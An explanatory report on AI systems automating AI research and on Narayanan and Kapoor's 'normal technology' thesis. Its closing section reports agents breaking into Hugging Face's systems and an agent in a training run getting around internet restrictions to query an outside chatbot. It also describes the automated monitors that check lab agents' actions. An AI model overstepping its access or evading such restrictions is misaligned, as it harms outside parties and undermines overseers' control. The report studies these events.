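# AI that automates its own research, and whether AI is still a normal technology

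## How a technology normally advances, and how AI models are made

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to make better AI systems by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, already use their own models for part of this work. People who study AI disagree about how much this could change the pace at which AI affects the wider world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the normal-technology view, which holds that AI is a transformative general-purpose technology like electricity and that its effects arrive at the pace at which people and organizations adopt it. Critics answer that AI able to do AI research could advance inside a few laboratories without wider adoption. Their argument has six premises.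 To follow either side, a reader needs some knowledge of how technologies spread and how a laboratory makes a model.

### Four stages from a method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the path from a technical advance to its effects on society into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text). Innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may require changes to firms' structure, social norms and laws.

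In slides that the World Bank published under the same title, Narayanan gave each stage an example, a way to measure it and a set of speed limits. The table combines these with the limits in the essay.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) | Herding around popular ideas; hardware and cost |
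| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without AI | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn; caution where errors are dangerous |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

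Narayanan and Kapoor note that, at the invention stage, AI researchers have tended to crowd around fashionable ideas, and that for decades they sidelined neural networks, the basis of all current language models. A shortage of suitable chips also held neural networks back.

The need to learn in the real world limits innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the technology. That loop took over two decades because safety restricted how much each round could expand on the one before.

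Adoption can look faster than it is. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The electric motor is the standard precedent for diffusion. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

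Duke University Hospital's experience with a diagnostic model illustrates the stages on a small scale. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes how the hospital adopted Sepsis Watch, a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians proposed the project in October 2015, work began in April 2016, and the system went live on 5 November 2018. The team had to invent a new combination of machine-learning methods to estimate each patient's risk every hour. It then had to turn the model into a product, a web application that drew new data from the hospital's records every five minutes.

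Much of the remaining effort went into working with staff. An earlier warning system had worn them out with alarms, so the team sent the new alerts to a group of rapid-response nurses, who phoned the emergency doctors about each high-risk patient. A doctor had to confirm the diagnosis before a patient went onto the treatment list. The hospital trained staff, defined who was responsible for what, and worked to build trust between the groups. Three years after the proposal, the system served one emergency department with about 200 visits a day, and its expansion to two more hospitals depended on the results there. Sendak and colleagues called successful projects of this kind exceedingly rare.

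The four stages also affect one another. Products improve through use, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast that AI's effects will be gradual, unfolding over decades, on this loop between innovation and diffusion. They think this forecast holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them.

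### How a laboratory makes a model

AI R&D, the work of making better models, falls entirely within the invention stage. It starts with an idea for changing a model's mathematical structure, the way it learns, or the data it learns from. Engineers turn the idea into code and try it on a small model first, because a full-sized training run costs too much to repeat. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The models' developers used small-scale experiments to settle the key decisions before the stage that uses most of the computing power.

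Meanwhile, other staff prepare the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers and data workers collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. Some labelling still takes a lot of human labour.

The large training run, or pre-training, comes next. The parameters start at random values, and the computer adjusts them repeatedly as the model learns to predict how passages of text continue. The result is a base model, which is generally not yet suited to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In post-training, developers train the base model further on more specific material so that it follows instructions and carries out particular kinds of task. Many developers now add a stage between the two. The K2-Horizon team, for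 example, began adding examples of models acting as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, well before post-training. Developers evaluate the model throughout to track progress and catch abilities that have got worse, and they use the findings to change later data and training. Finally, the developer releases the model to customers or the public. It may also use the model on its own projects, often before releasing it or without releasing it at all, which is called internal deployment.

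People are involved at every step of making an AI model. They choose the ideas, write and check the code, interpret the experiments and decide what to train. Training compute is the computing power used to produce the final model. Experimental compute is the computing power used to try things out, and developers use much more of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI devoted about 10% of its 2024 R&D compute to final training runs and the other 90% to training that did not directly shape a public product.

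Other developers' published accounts show a similar balance. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), failed runs, searches for good settings and tests of data mixtures made up about 82% of combined development and training costs, compared with roughly 50% in earlier work with a simpler process. The share was 68.5% in pre-training and above 91% in every later stage. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that the final training of Moshi, a speech model, took less than 4% of the project's total compute. The figures differ in what they include, and both projects were smaller than OpenAI's, but trial and error used most of the computing power in all three cases.

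Researchers' salaries are also a large expense, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that puts salaries at about one third of the cost of training a model. A newer input is inference compute, the computing power needed to run a finished model. Laboratories use it for research when they have AI agents write code or run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on it.

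### Two measures of progress

A laboratory can make a more capable model by using more training compute or by using the same compute better. Algorithmic efficiency measures how well compute is used, and it doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that cover more of the process, or later models, range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

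Capability itself is harder to measure, because models soon reach the top of any one test. Benchmarks tend to stop being informative within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, draws on 41 benchmarks. The calculation, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the capability of each model (C), the difficulty of each benchmark (D) and how sharply the benchmark separates models (α), all at once, from the equation

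expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI cautions that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which makes the index overstate what those models can do.

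### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The idea that machines might improve themselves is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good gave its classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

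The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues trace its popularity, and perhaps its origin, to writings from 2001 and 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. Writers have since used it to mean any technology that helps to improve itself, a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, or progress that speeds up as it goes. Good's argument moves directly from a machine that can do the design work to an intelligence explosion, but there are four separate stages along the way, and a laboratory could reach one without reaching the next.

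The weakest is feedback, in which a system's outputs later become its inputs. A laboratory has feedback if its engineers use last year's model to help write training code. Most technologies have some feedback; engineers design new computers on old ones, for example. AI has had this kind of feedback for a long time.

Full automation of research is a much stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define R&D automatability as the point at which AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. A laboratory might pass that point and still employ researchers, because it was slow to reorganize or because regulation required it. Automation alone also does not determine the pace of progress. If a laboratory run entirely by AI takes 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency, and each improvement is harder to find than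 the last, the next doubling might take 15 months and the one after that 20.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In the same laboratory, with the same number of chips, the doublings would take 12 months, then 10, then 8. This happens if better AI speeds up research by more than the rising difficulty of further improvements slows it down, which could occur while people still do part of the work. The acceleration can end if research runs short of something that AI cannot supply, or if the methods being improved approach their natural limits.

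Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion strictly, as a path on which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This would happen if capabilities doubled in 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, because all the doublings together would fit within two years. Acceleration alone is not enough. If the doublings took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (a year divided by one, two, three, four and so on), each would be quicker than the last, but their total length would grow without limit, so capabilities would never become infinite. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so the strict definition describes how an equation behaves until some limit outside it takes effect. Good used the term more loosely, requiring only that machines leave human intelligence far behind.

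## The argument that automated research needs no diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on a loop between innovation and diffusion that depends on outside customers. A laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one is both developer and user, so it does not have to wait for customers to reorganize their work. Critics of the normal-technology view start their argument from this exception.

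*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes the case most directly. It comes from Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They think Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Most of their case rests on adoption by the laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, are unusually skilled at using AI, and have no particular obstacle to putting a new model to work quickly. Alexander and his co-authors expect a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that can do things now judged beyond AI.

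### Six premises and three conclusions

Written out in full, the six premises are:

1. A laboratory can adopt AI for its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy.
2. AI can do enough of that research.
3. Using AI this way speeds up progress despite bottlenecks, such as limited computing power for experiments.
4. The gains extend to abilities that matter outside AI research.
5. The laboratory can pay for the work without broad adoption of its products.
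6. The result matters to the world before the laboratory releases it, or soon after.

People draw three conclusions of very different strength from these premises. The weakest is that AI progress gets faster. The next is that the acceleration sustains itself. The strongest is that AI is not a normal technology, because the speed of adoption would no longer limit how soon its largest effects arrive.

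| Premise | Weak: faster progress | Middle: self-sustaining acceleration | Strong: not a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption inside the laboratory | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. AI does enough of the research | Some of the work | Enough that better AI keeps raising the pace | Enough for a large gain in capability |
| 3. Progress speeds up despite bottlenecks | By any amount | By more than the rising difficulty of new improvements slows it | By enough to outrun adaptation outside |
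| 4. Gains extend beyond AI research | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| 5. Money without broad adoption | Not needed while current funding lasts | Current spending must continue | Needed until the gains arrive |
| 6. Effects before or soon after release | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The strong conclusion could hold without the middle one. Automation might let a laboratory make ten years of progress in three and then run out of improvements to find. The acceleration would not have sustained itself, but firms and legislatures would have had three years instead of ten to prepare for the resulting systems. The middle conclusion could also hold without the strong one, because a laboratory might get faster and faster at improving models on tasks that a computer can check while people outside it notice little beyond lower prices.

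Some people reject the word "normal" without using any of these premises. They point out that electricity and engines supplied power for human plans, whereas AI can take over some of the thinking. This claim about the nature of AI is compatible with slow diffusion, so it does little to challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual effects.

### Who defends which conclusion

Staff at the laboratories often say that self-improvement has already begun. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that it is already happening "in the broadest sense". The article also reports OpenAI's statement that its model GPT-5.3-Codex helped to build itself. These claims establish that there is feedback, but not whether or how much it speeds up research, so even the weak conclusion needs further evidence.

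In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a frontier model could train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. He bases this on public test results. In one test, PostTrainBench, AI agents try to improve a small open model by training it further. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for versions made by human experts. In another, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

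Both tests produce a score that a computer can check. Clark accepts that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks it may not have to. As he describes it, the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it. He gives 2027 a lower probability because automating research may need more original ideas. If AI is not automating its own research by the end of 2028, he will take it as a sign that current methods are fundamentally deficient.

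Clark's percentages are judgements, since he does not calculate the 60% from the test scores. They are only about premise 2, that AI can do enough of the research, and not about how fast progress would then be. Clark expects AI's wider effects to slow down where digital work meets the physical world, as in drug trials, so his view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's on part of premise 6.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, assumes substantial automation and asks what it would change. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he compares AI progress to a sports car passing a bystander at 200 miles per hour. In the bearish scenario, a second car passes at 300, which would feel enormously different to the people inside but might look the same to the bystander. In the bullish scenario, the second car has taught itself to fly, and the people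 at the wheel can describe how it flies but did not design the change.

Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research staff to show how widely the outcomes could vary. Of the staff, 800 look for efficiency gains within the current approach and 200 look for new approaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the yearly efficiency gain at one laboratory at about fourfold. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many automated researchers would raise the yearly gain to 40-fold. Ball finds that unlikely, because the human staff may already have been finding most of the practical gains. He also considers cases in which the yearly gain rises to eightfold or only to 4.8-fold. In the most pessimistic case, the automated researchers find only what people would have found anyway, but sooner.

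All of these cases except the first could be consistent with the normal-technology view. Ball calls his bearish scenario "AI as a normal exponentially self-improving technology". He also expects laboratories to open much larger data centres during 2026, so something other than automation could explain faster progress that year. Ball published the second part a week later with the subtitle "What is the policymaker to do?". He had already announced its thesis that automated research would change the field enough to justify targeted policy whichever scenario came true. This claim is weaker than the strong conclusion and requires fewer premises.

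Many specialists consider the middle conclusion at least possible. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Twenty of them rated it a "severe and urgent" risk. The sample is small, and experts who said an explosion could happen may still think it improbable. Still, the answers show that concern about the feedback loop extends well beyond the AI Futures Project.

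Others accept the weak conclusion but doubt the middle one. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, is undecided about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and unsure how much the debate matters in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. Someone who shares that expectation could move towards the strong conclusion without settling the middle one.

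### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept and deny

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI self-improvement might bring "unbounded speedups in methods". They think a gradual rise in automation is more likely than a single breakthrough, because AI development already relies heavily on AI. Alexander and colleagues reply that their own model contains no sudden jump. A curve can be continuous and still become extremely steep, so gradual automation is compatible with very fast progress.

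Their doubts about premise 3, that automation speeds up progress, come from the history of science. They cite research by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. By analogy, a large volume of automated research could produce many results without changing a field's direction much. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan adds that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas, though he thinks it is too early to know whether this will hurt the companies. The citation evidence applies less to work inside a laboratory, because human scientists compete for each other's attention, while an agent looking for a cheaper way to train a model can succeed without anyone citing it. The evidence is more relevant to the search for new approaches,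 where researchers have to decide which unfamiliar idea deserves computing power.

On premise 2, Narayanan distinguishes several things that commentators tend to conflate, including handing over tasks, automating a whole process and making faster progress. He was responding to a chart in which Anthropic rated how much of its research AI carried out. The chart showed zero for the highest level of automation. He expects people to give AI any task they can specify well and to keep the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. Humans would then remain a bottleneck even if AI did all the specified tasks, and he welcomes this because it keeps people in control.

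The main disagreement concerns premises 4 and 6, which only the strong conclusion needs. Alexander and colleagues call self-improvement their key point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their view does not depend on self-improvement, because the limits they rely on are external. Narayanan developed this answer in a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He distinguishes four achievements, and argues that none implies any of the others: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A laboratory might greatly improve speed and efficiency, which it can measure, without making its models more creative, which nobody knows how to test properly. And a better model could not remove the need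 for clinical trials.

Narayanan also shows that "self-improvement" can mean a wide range of things. At one end, a language model proposes many small changes to its own design or data, and software tests them and keeps those that work. Tools for automated machine learning have done similar things for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas now go into AI systems. A company could announce self-improvement after achieving the first, even if it is still far from the second.

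Narayanan and Kapoor contest premises 1 and 5 much less. They do not argue that laboratories are slow to use their own models. They do observe in the guide that developers are reluctantly coming to accept that success may depend on building products and encouraging adoption. If so, a laboratory's research budget still depends partly on diffusion.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a significant concession on premise 6. In a May 2026 essay, they explain that slow diffusion supports their argument about jobs but not their argument about misuse. Unlike a hospital, an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy regulators before AI changes its work. For misuse, they rely on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A capability could therefore matter soon after release even if the wider economy hardly changed.

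In 2025 they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to self-improvement, but they concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling self-improvement achievable in the laboratory and describing the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. This is in tension with the earlier claim that the argument holds however fast methods improve. The two positions are compatible if the earlier claim is a strong expectation about external limits that could be mistaken. In that case, evidence of self-improvement should reduce confidence in the normal-technology view without refuting it.

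Alexander and colleagues think AI could remove some of the external limits itself, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. They already assume premise 4 here, because an AI that is excellent at improving training code would also have to become excellent at politics and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

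### Computers that design computers

Computers have helped engineers design computers for decades. Engineers describe in code what a chip should do, and software turns the description into a circuit, arranges the parts on the silicon and simulates the result before a factory makes the chip. The new chips then run the software that helps design the next ones. Chips improved very quickly, but the industry kept needing more engineers and more expensive factories, and businesses took decades to reorganize around computers. The weak conclusion was plausible for chips, but the middle and strong conclusions did not follow.

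The comparison shows that AI helping to build AI is not enough to establish that AI is abnormal. The critics need to point to something that chip design lacked. One difference is the time between finishing an improvement and using it. A chip company has to manufacture a new design, and it depends on sales to pay for the next factory, so each round of improvement passes through the outside economy. A laboratory can copy a newly trained model and put it to work on research in the same data centre. This strengthens premise 1. However, the laboratory still has to buy chips, so the difference applies mainly to improvements in software.

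A second difference is that a better model can take over more kinds of work. A faster chip runs the same design program in less time, but an engineer still has to decide what to build. A better language model may be able to plan an experiment that the previous model could only code. If this continues, people will have to do a smaller share of the research with each generation. Earlier advances in programming are a partial counterexample. Narayanan notes that each wave of tools since machine code made programmers nearly ten times as productive, while employment in software engineering grew about 10,000-fold. People kept moving to work that the new tools could not do. But progress can speed up even while employment grows, and those tools were never likely to take over the new work as well.

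How closely AI research resembles chip design therefore depends on how much of the loop still passes through people. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies systems partly by human involvement, from those with a person in the loop to those that run without one. It describes bounded self-refinement, which converges on a result that people can evaluate, as already industrial practice, and open-ended self-improvement as a separate ambition. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* likewise attributes current progress to researchers who combine many specialized tools rather than to one machine that rewrites itself, and that description would also fit a chip-design team.

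Even the critics describe an important role for people, for now. Ball finds that models often fail completely at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas, and he expects people to keep bargaining over how scarce computing power is divided between projects. Narayanan quotes a September 2026 statement from OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". He considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power, because it is where people could lose their say over what AI becomes.

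## Adoption inside a laboratory, and what public adoption statistics can show of it

Premise 1 is that a laboratory can adopt AI for its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Most of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which published detailed figures about themselves in 2026.

### Why a laboratory can move faster than its customers

Duke University Hospital needed three years to get a diagnostic model into one emergency department. An AI laboratory can skip most of what took the hospital so long. The researchers who use a coding agent are colleagues of the people who build it, so a complaint about the tool reaches someone who can fix it. The company does not have to buy anything or send its data to a supplier. Researchers can also try the tool before they know how reliable it is, because a bad experiment wastes computing power rather than harming a patient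 as a wrong diagnosis does.

American laboratories do not need a regulator's approval to use their own models for research, but a California law quoted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) requires each large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

A laboratory can also use a model before anyone else has it. The charts in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* show Claude Mythos Preview twice, once when staff gained access and again when Anthropic released it. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed for *When AI starts writing itself*, around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. They reasoned that a company's valuation depends on showing investors its best work. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit,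 told Transformer that this incentive might weaken once internal systems drove most of the progress. Premise 1 requires only that the model be useful for research, not that it be secret or that the laboratory have a long head start.

OpenAI may have provided an example in summer 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart of what OpenAI's median researcher spends on coding agents. Spending held at around $150 a day from June into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they adopted it within weeks. But a more expensive model would raise spending even if researchers gave it no more work than before.

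Developers may give their own staff a better research tool than they sell. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping users build frontier language models, and that it would not tell users when this happened. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison reports that Anthropic withdrew it after researchers objected.

Access does not fully explain the speed of adoption, and the type of work seems to matter too. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of coding agents has grown faster among the company's researchers than among its other teams, although they all work for the maker of the tool. Laboratories are an extreme case within programming, a field that has adopted AI quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily.

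### What the laboratories report about their own use

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

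The share of code Claude writes also shows little about who made the decisions. Suppose an engineer spends a day working out what a program should do, and Claude then writes it in ten minutes. Claude wrote 100% of the code, but the engineer did nearly all the work that took time. Anthropic's 80% figure is good evidence that its staff have changed how they work, but much weaker evidence of how much of the research they have handed over to Claude.

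Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 in an attempt to measure the second quantity. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic rates its R&D tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

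According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the index on internal records, including staff Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. The index may therefore miss work that nobody wrote down, and it relies on Claude to judge Claude's contribution. The sharp boundaries between levels can also exaggerate small changes. If an engineer used to give an agent several instructions during a task and now gives it one at the start, the task might move from AL3 to AL4 even though the engineer saves only a few minutes.

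Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the report the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. This claim goes further than the index supports, because the index measures how much supervision the work needs. A laboratory could delegate a quarter of its research without finishing it any sooner.

OpenAI has published measures of how heavily its researchers use agents. One is the agents' total running time, divided into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Running time includes failed attempts, so 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to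 the work of 3.1 extra people.

OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but the increase is hard to interpret without the exact starting point. A 100-fold rise from 0.01% would bring coding to 1% of research compute, while the same rise from 0.5% would bring it to half.

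OpenAI's classification of the text its agents produced is more informative. It used a list of research activities that also came from Epoch AI. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August all categories had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. Some teams had held regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

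All these figures come from the companies, whose staff may have reasons to exaggerate. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that an internal survey on model use was little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. However, the code share and the agents' running time come from records rather than opinions, and two competing companies report steep increases in the same period. Premise 1 is well supported for writing code and running experiments, but the companies' figures show little adoption so far for deciding what to research.

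### What still slows adoption inside a laboratory

Code review is the most visible obstacle. A second engineer traditionally reads each change before it joins the shared codebase, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic describes human review as a future bottleneck, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it is already the constraint inside the company. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes first. When it tested this automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service and missed the rest.

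Agents also need human attention while they work. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who runs four agents at once has to keep returning to each of them.

Trust depends partly on the quality of the work. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. One employee describes days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who do less of the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it.

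Permissions and security slow agents much less than review does, at least the way Anthropic handles them. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them.

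The delay is small because machines do almost all the checking. If a person spent one second approving each action, a billion approvals would take nearly 35,000 eight-hour days. At this scale, Anthropic must therefore choose between fast adoption and close human control of individual actions.

Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments, train models or serve paying customers. At outside prices, an OpenAI researcher's agents would cost about $150,000 a year at $600 a working day, or about $1.75 million at $7,000 a day. OpenAI pays less to run its own models, but when chips are scarce, it gives up revenue or other research by using those chips for agents. OpenAI reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. It notes that its supply of computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may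 not account for the whole increase.

In summer 2026 the laboratories restricted their own work for safety reasons, which was a new kind of friction. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service on 20 July, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

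Such measures can slow research, but the one OpenAI described did not halt it. On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. This implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only around 2%. Researchers had found other work for the chips, though it may have been less valuable.

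OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. Coding agents work through inference with tool use, so the pause directly restricted internal deployment. Researchers could still use weaker models, but they would lose some of the advantage of having the best model first.

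The pauses weaken the claim, made by Alexander and his co-authors in 2025, that a laboratory has no particular obstacle to using a new model quickly. As agents gain more access and become more capable, they can do more harm, which gives the laboratory more reason to slow down. The pauses do not refute premise 1, because the laboratories were not waiting for customers to adopt anything.

### What the Census figures measure

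The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share that answered yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The question stayed the same, so rewording doesn't explain the rise. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in nearly five more years, although adoption rarely grows at a constant rate.

A survey that reports the percentage of firms using AI counts each firm once, however heavy its use. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot and a laboratory that runs 30,000 research agents are both users. Anthropic and OpenAI were users in both November 2025 and July 2026, and their answers would have been the same whether Claude had taken over all of Anthropic's research in between or none of it. Even if a few laboratories had changed their answers, the percentage would not have visibly changed, because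 it represents millions of firms.

The Census series would therefore look the same whether or not the laboratories had sped up. Its growth rate, slow or fast, is not evidence for or against premise 1.

Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that this is not a defect. Their thesis is about when AI affects society, so they need to know what ordinary firms do, and a laboratory's internal practices matter only if they eventually change something outside it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic as proof of rapid economic change. That share rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in about 15 months, while AI adoption among American firms rose by a few percentage points over roughly half that time. The contrast fits the view that invention can outpace diffusion.

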